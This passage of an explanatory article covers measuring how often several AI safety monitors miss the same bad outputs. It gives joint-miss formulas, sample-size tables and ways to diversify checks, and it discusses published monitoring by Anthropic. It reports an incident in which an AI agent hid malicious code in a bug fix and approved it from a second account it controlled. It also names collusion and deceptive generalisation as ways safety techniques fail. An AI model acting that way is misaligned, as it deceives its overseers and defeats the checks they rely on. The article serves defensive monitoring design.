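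Majority voting protected well against one unusually bad program but poorly against mistakes that several programs shared. It lowered the average from 387 failures per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the single programs averaged only 173. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those contained at least two programs that had never failed on their own. Among the other 7,000 groups, only 22% outvoted every failure. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, about the same number as many of the faulty programs did alone.

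Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a vote of five did so 91% of the time. The improvement was 44% of what independence would have allowed. For votes among programs from one model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size. These results suggest that five differently worded prompts to one monitor would add little on unusual inputs.

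### Measuring joint misses

The same method works for monitors. A developer first collects labelled examples of the failure they fear from sources that don't depend on the monitors, such as incident records or staged misbehaviour. Examples that a monitor caught in the past would make its miss rate look too low. The developer also needs to fix each monitor's alarm threshold in advance, at a false-alarm rate they could accept in use. Part of the test set should cover a kind of misbehaviour that none of the monitors were trained on. For reward models, the test set should include answers from a system already trained against them.

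All the monitors then judge the same T examples. If two of them miss F₁ and F₂, Nogueira and colleagues' formulas give the number both would miss by chance:

expected joint misses = F₁F₂ / T

variance = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

With more monitors, the expected number that all of them miss is T times the product of their miss rates.

Suppose a developer tests monitors A and B on 600 bad outputs of familiar kinds and 200 of a new kind.

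| Bad outputs | A misses | B misses | Both miss, expected | Both miss, observed | Joint-miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 familiar | 24 | 30 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.0% (0.4–2.2%) |
| 200 new | 50 | 60 | 15 | 36 | 18% (13–24%) |
| All 800 | 74 | 90 | 8.3 | 42 | 5.3% (3.8–7.0%) |

Chance does not plausibly explain either overlap. On the new kind, the 36 joint misses are more than seven standard deviations (of 2.8 each) above the expected 15. On the familiar kinds, the counts are too small to judge by standard deviations, but an exact calculation shows that independent monitors would jointly miss six or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. Shape of Code also recommends exact methods when failures are rare.

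The pair is far more dangerous on new outputs, where it misses 18% of the bad ones, even though the ratio of observed to expected joint misses is only 2.4 there, compared with 5 on familiar outputs. The joint-miss rate is therefore the figure to act on, while the ratio measures the error from multiplying the individual rates. B caught only 14 of the 50 new outputs that A missed. The bottom row depends on the developer's choice of 600 familiar and 200 new outputs, so it would mislead anyone who expects a different mix in use.

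### How many failures are enough?

Joint misses may still be possible even if a developer sees none in testing. If the true joint-miss rate is r, the chance of seeing none in T independent examples is (1 − r)ᵀ. Setting this to 5% shows that a developer needs roughly 3/r examples with no joint misses to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r.

| Claimed joint-miss rate | Examples needed with no joint miss | Examples needed with one joint miss |
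|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.25% | 1,197 | about 1,900 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum numbers. Two independent monitors that each miss 5% have a joint-miss rate of 0.25%, but the chance of seeing no joint misses in 299 examples is only 47%. A developer who wants to show that the rate is below 1% should therefore collect more than 299 examples.

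The examples also have to be separate failures. Three hundred paraphrases of 30 incidents may carry little more information than the 30 incidents, and 30 clean results only show that the rate is below about 10%.

If three independent monitors each miss 5%, their joint miss rate would be 0.0125%. Showing a rate below that would take about 24,000 examples with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same objection to N-version programming. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers assume it.

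### What a test without labels can find

The consistency test is an easier first step. It counts the cases in which two checks both accept a claim and its opposite. For monitors, the two statements could be "This session contains an attempt to disable logging" and "This session contains no attempt to disable logging".

The test misses shared mistakes that involve no contradiction, so it gives only a range for the rate of false agreement. Suppose that in 100 sessions, two monitors both accept both statements 6 times and agree on exactly one of the two statements 84 times. The rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

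How much the test reveals depends on how the monitors answer. When Gorbett and colleagues used models' direct answers, joint contradictions made up 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, largely because the models tended to say yes. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. For probes trained on both statements in each pair, the share was 5–39% on three of the four datasets. The test also fails if a badly written pair contains two true statements or two false ones.

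A developer with some labelled data can also look for mistakes that two monitors share. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to rank statements that two probes had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The classifier ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but about 65% of the time on new ones. Probes trained to recognise true statements did better on familiar datasets, at 90%, so a developer may catch more shared mistakes by improving the monitors than by studying where they agree.

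### Choosing a different second check

A fairly inaccurate second check can be worth more than a more accurate one that closely resembles the first. If a monitor misses 5% of bad outputs, and a second monitor has the same miss rate and an error correlation of 0.4 with the first, both will miss 2.15% of bad outputs. An independent check that missed 43% of bad outputs would do as well, because 0.05 × 0.43 is also 2.15%. This comparison assumes that both options raise about the same number of false alarms.

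Developers have several ways to make the second check different.

| Source of difference | What the checks may still share | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Other training examples | Base model, labelling rules | With separate halves of the data, probes' error correlation fell by 0.04 and false agreement stayed the same |
| Separate pretraining | Text sources, preference labels | Less reward hacking, but every member still rewarded lists and long summaries |
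| Another developer | Public text, training methods | A panel of five gained 0.1 to 0.5 of an independent check |
| Other evidence | Definition of misbehaviour | Test results in place of one of seven code judges raised accuracy by 3.2 points |
| Exact rule | Definition of misbehaviour | Reliable for what the rule covers, blind to everything else |
| Human review | Definition of misbehaviour, ambiguous cases | Ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, nine models 2.2 |

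Checks that use different evidence or exact rules look most promising for actions that leave a trace. A rule that blocks any change to the logging settings doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the agent's explanation. Safety engineers use the same principle when they protect a nuclear plant with shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment building, which Bishop cites as subsystems with different functions. Using different evidence doesn't guarantee independent errors, though, since probes that read models' activations had errors at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

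The definition of misbehaviour appears in half the rows because even very different checks may rely on it. Bishop found that the specification was the main source of common faults in early software experiments. In one, with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of those 12 were among the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. For monitors, the equivalent of the specification is the policy text in the prompt or the guide that human labellers follow. If that text is vague about, say, whether an agent may create its own user account, every check that follows it could pass the same bad action, so clarifying it would help them all.

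Developers can also train ensemble members explicitly to differ. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained members to differ in which examples have similar internal features. In image models, these ensembles clearly beat ordinary ones when a simple classifier used their features. In language models, none of the many variations tested predicted unfamiliar text better than an ensemble from ordinary random starts. Negative correlation learning, which rewards members for making different predictions, gave no significant gain, and neither did giving extra training weight to wrong or overconfident predictions. Yunis measured prediction loss rather than joint misses, but the results give developers little reason to rely on training language-model monitors to differ.

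Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the practices then used to diversify software in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, and concluded that existing knowledge didn't support any strong general recommendation there either. A developer can use the table to choose candidate checks, but still has to count the cases they miss together.

### Listing shared weaknesses

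When a failure is too rare or too far in the future to test, a developer can at least list which faults would defeat which checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions that could defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

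Three techniques that fit easily into current training share nearly all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the seven failure conditions threaten all three, and collusion also threatens the two that rely on AI supervision. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training and then generalises dangerously. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations, shares only this weakness with debate between AI systems, so Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining the two.

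They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into parts for AI systems, as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. The yes-or-no entries also give no probabilities, and two techniques with the same weakness needn't fail on the same occasion. Still, the format suits monitors well, because a developer can list each monitor's base model, training labels, policy text and source of logs, then look for any item they all depend on.

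### What Anthropic has published about its monitors

Anthropic listed several layers of monitoring in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including automatic offline monitoring of its coding tool, monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and whatever staff notice in ordinary use. These layers use different evidence, which should help, but the list doesn't show how often all of them miss the same action.

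Testing one part of a monitoring system doesn't show that the whole system works. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, states that red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a defence, covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than all of it.

In its August report, Anthropic described two offline monitors for internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One used Claude Opus 4.6 to read every extended-reasoning output from common agent setups. The agents presumably ran on Claude models too, so the monitor could share some of their mistakes.

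Counting approvals can also mislead, as an incident in the August report shows. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent hid malicious code inside a real bug fix for an open-source project, then approved the change from a second account it controlled, which made the approval look like a separate check.

### When a connected ensemble is worth having

A connected ensemble can still improve a single check. Averaging its members reduces mistakes that each made separately, such as those from random label errors, and often improves calibration. Finetune ensembles need no extra pretraining, and they beat single reward models in all of Eisenstein and colleagues' comparisons on summaries and assistant replies. They make most sense when the developer has only one suitable pretrained model and tests show that its fine-tuned copies make many separate mistakes.

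When ensemble members make correlated errors, the effective number of checks soon levels off, so the first few members bring most of the benefit. After two or three members, computing time is usually better used on a check that relies on different evidence.

When several monitors come from one pretrained model, the developer should count them as one check and measure the miss rate for the whole group, unless a test of how often they miss the same cases supports a stronger claim.
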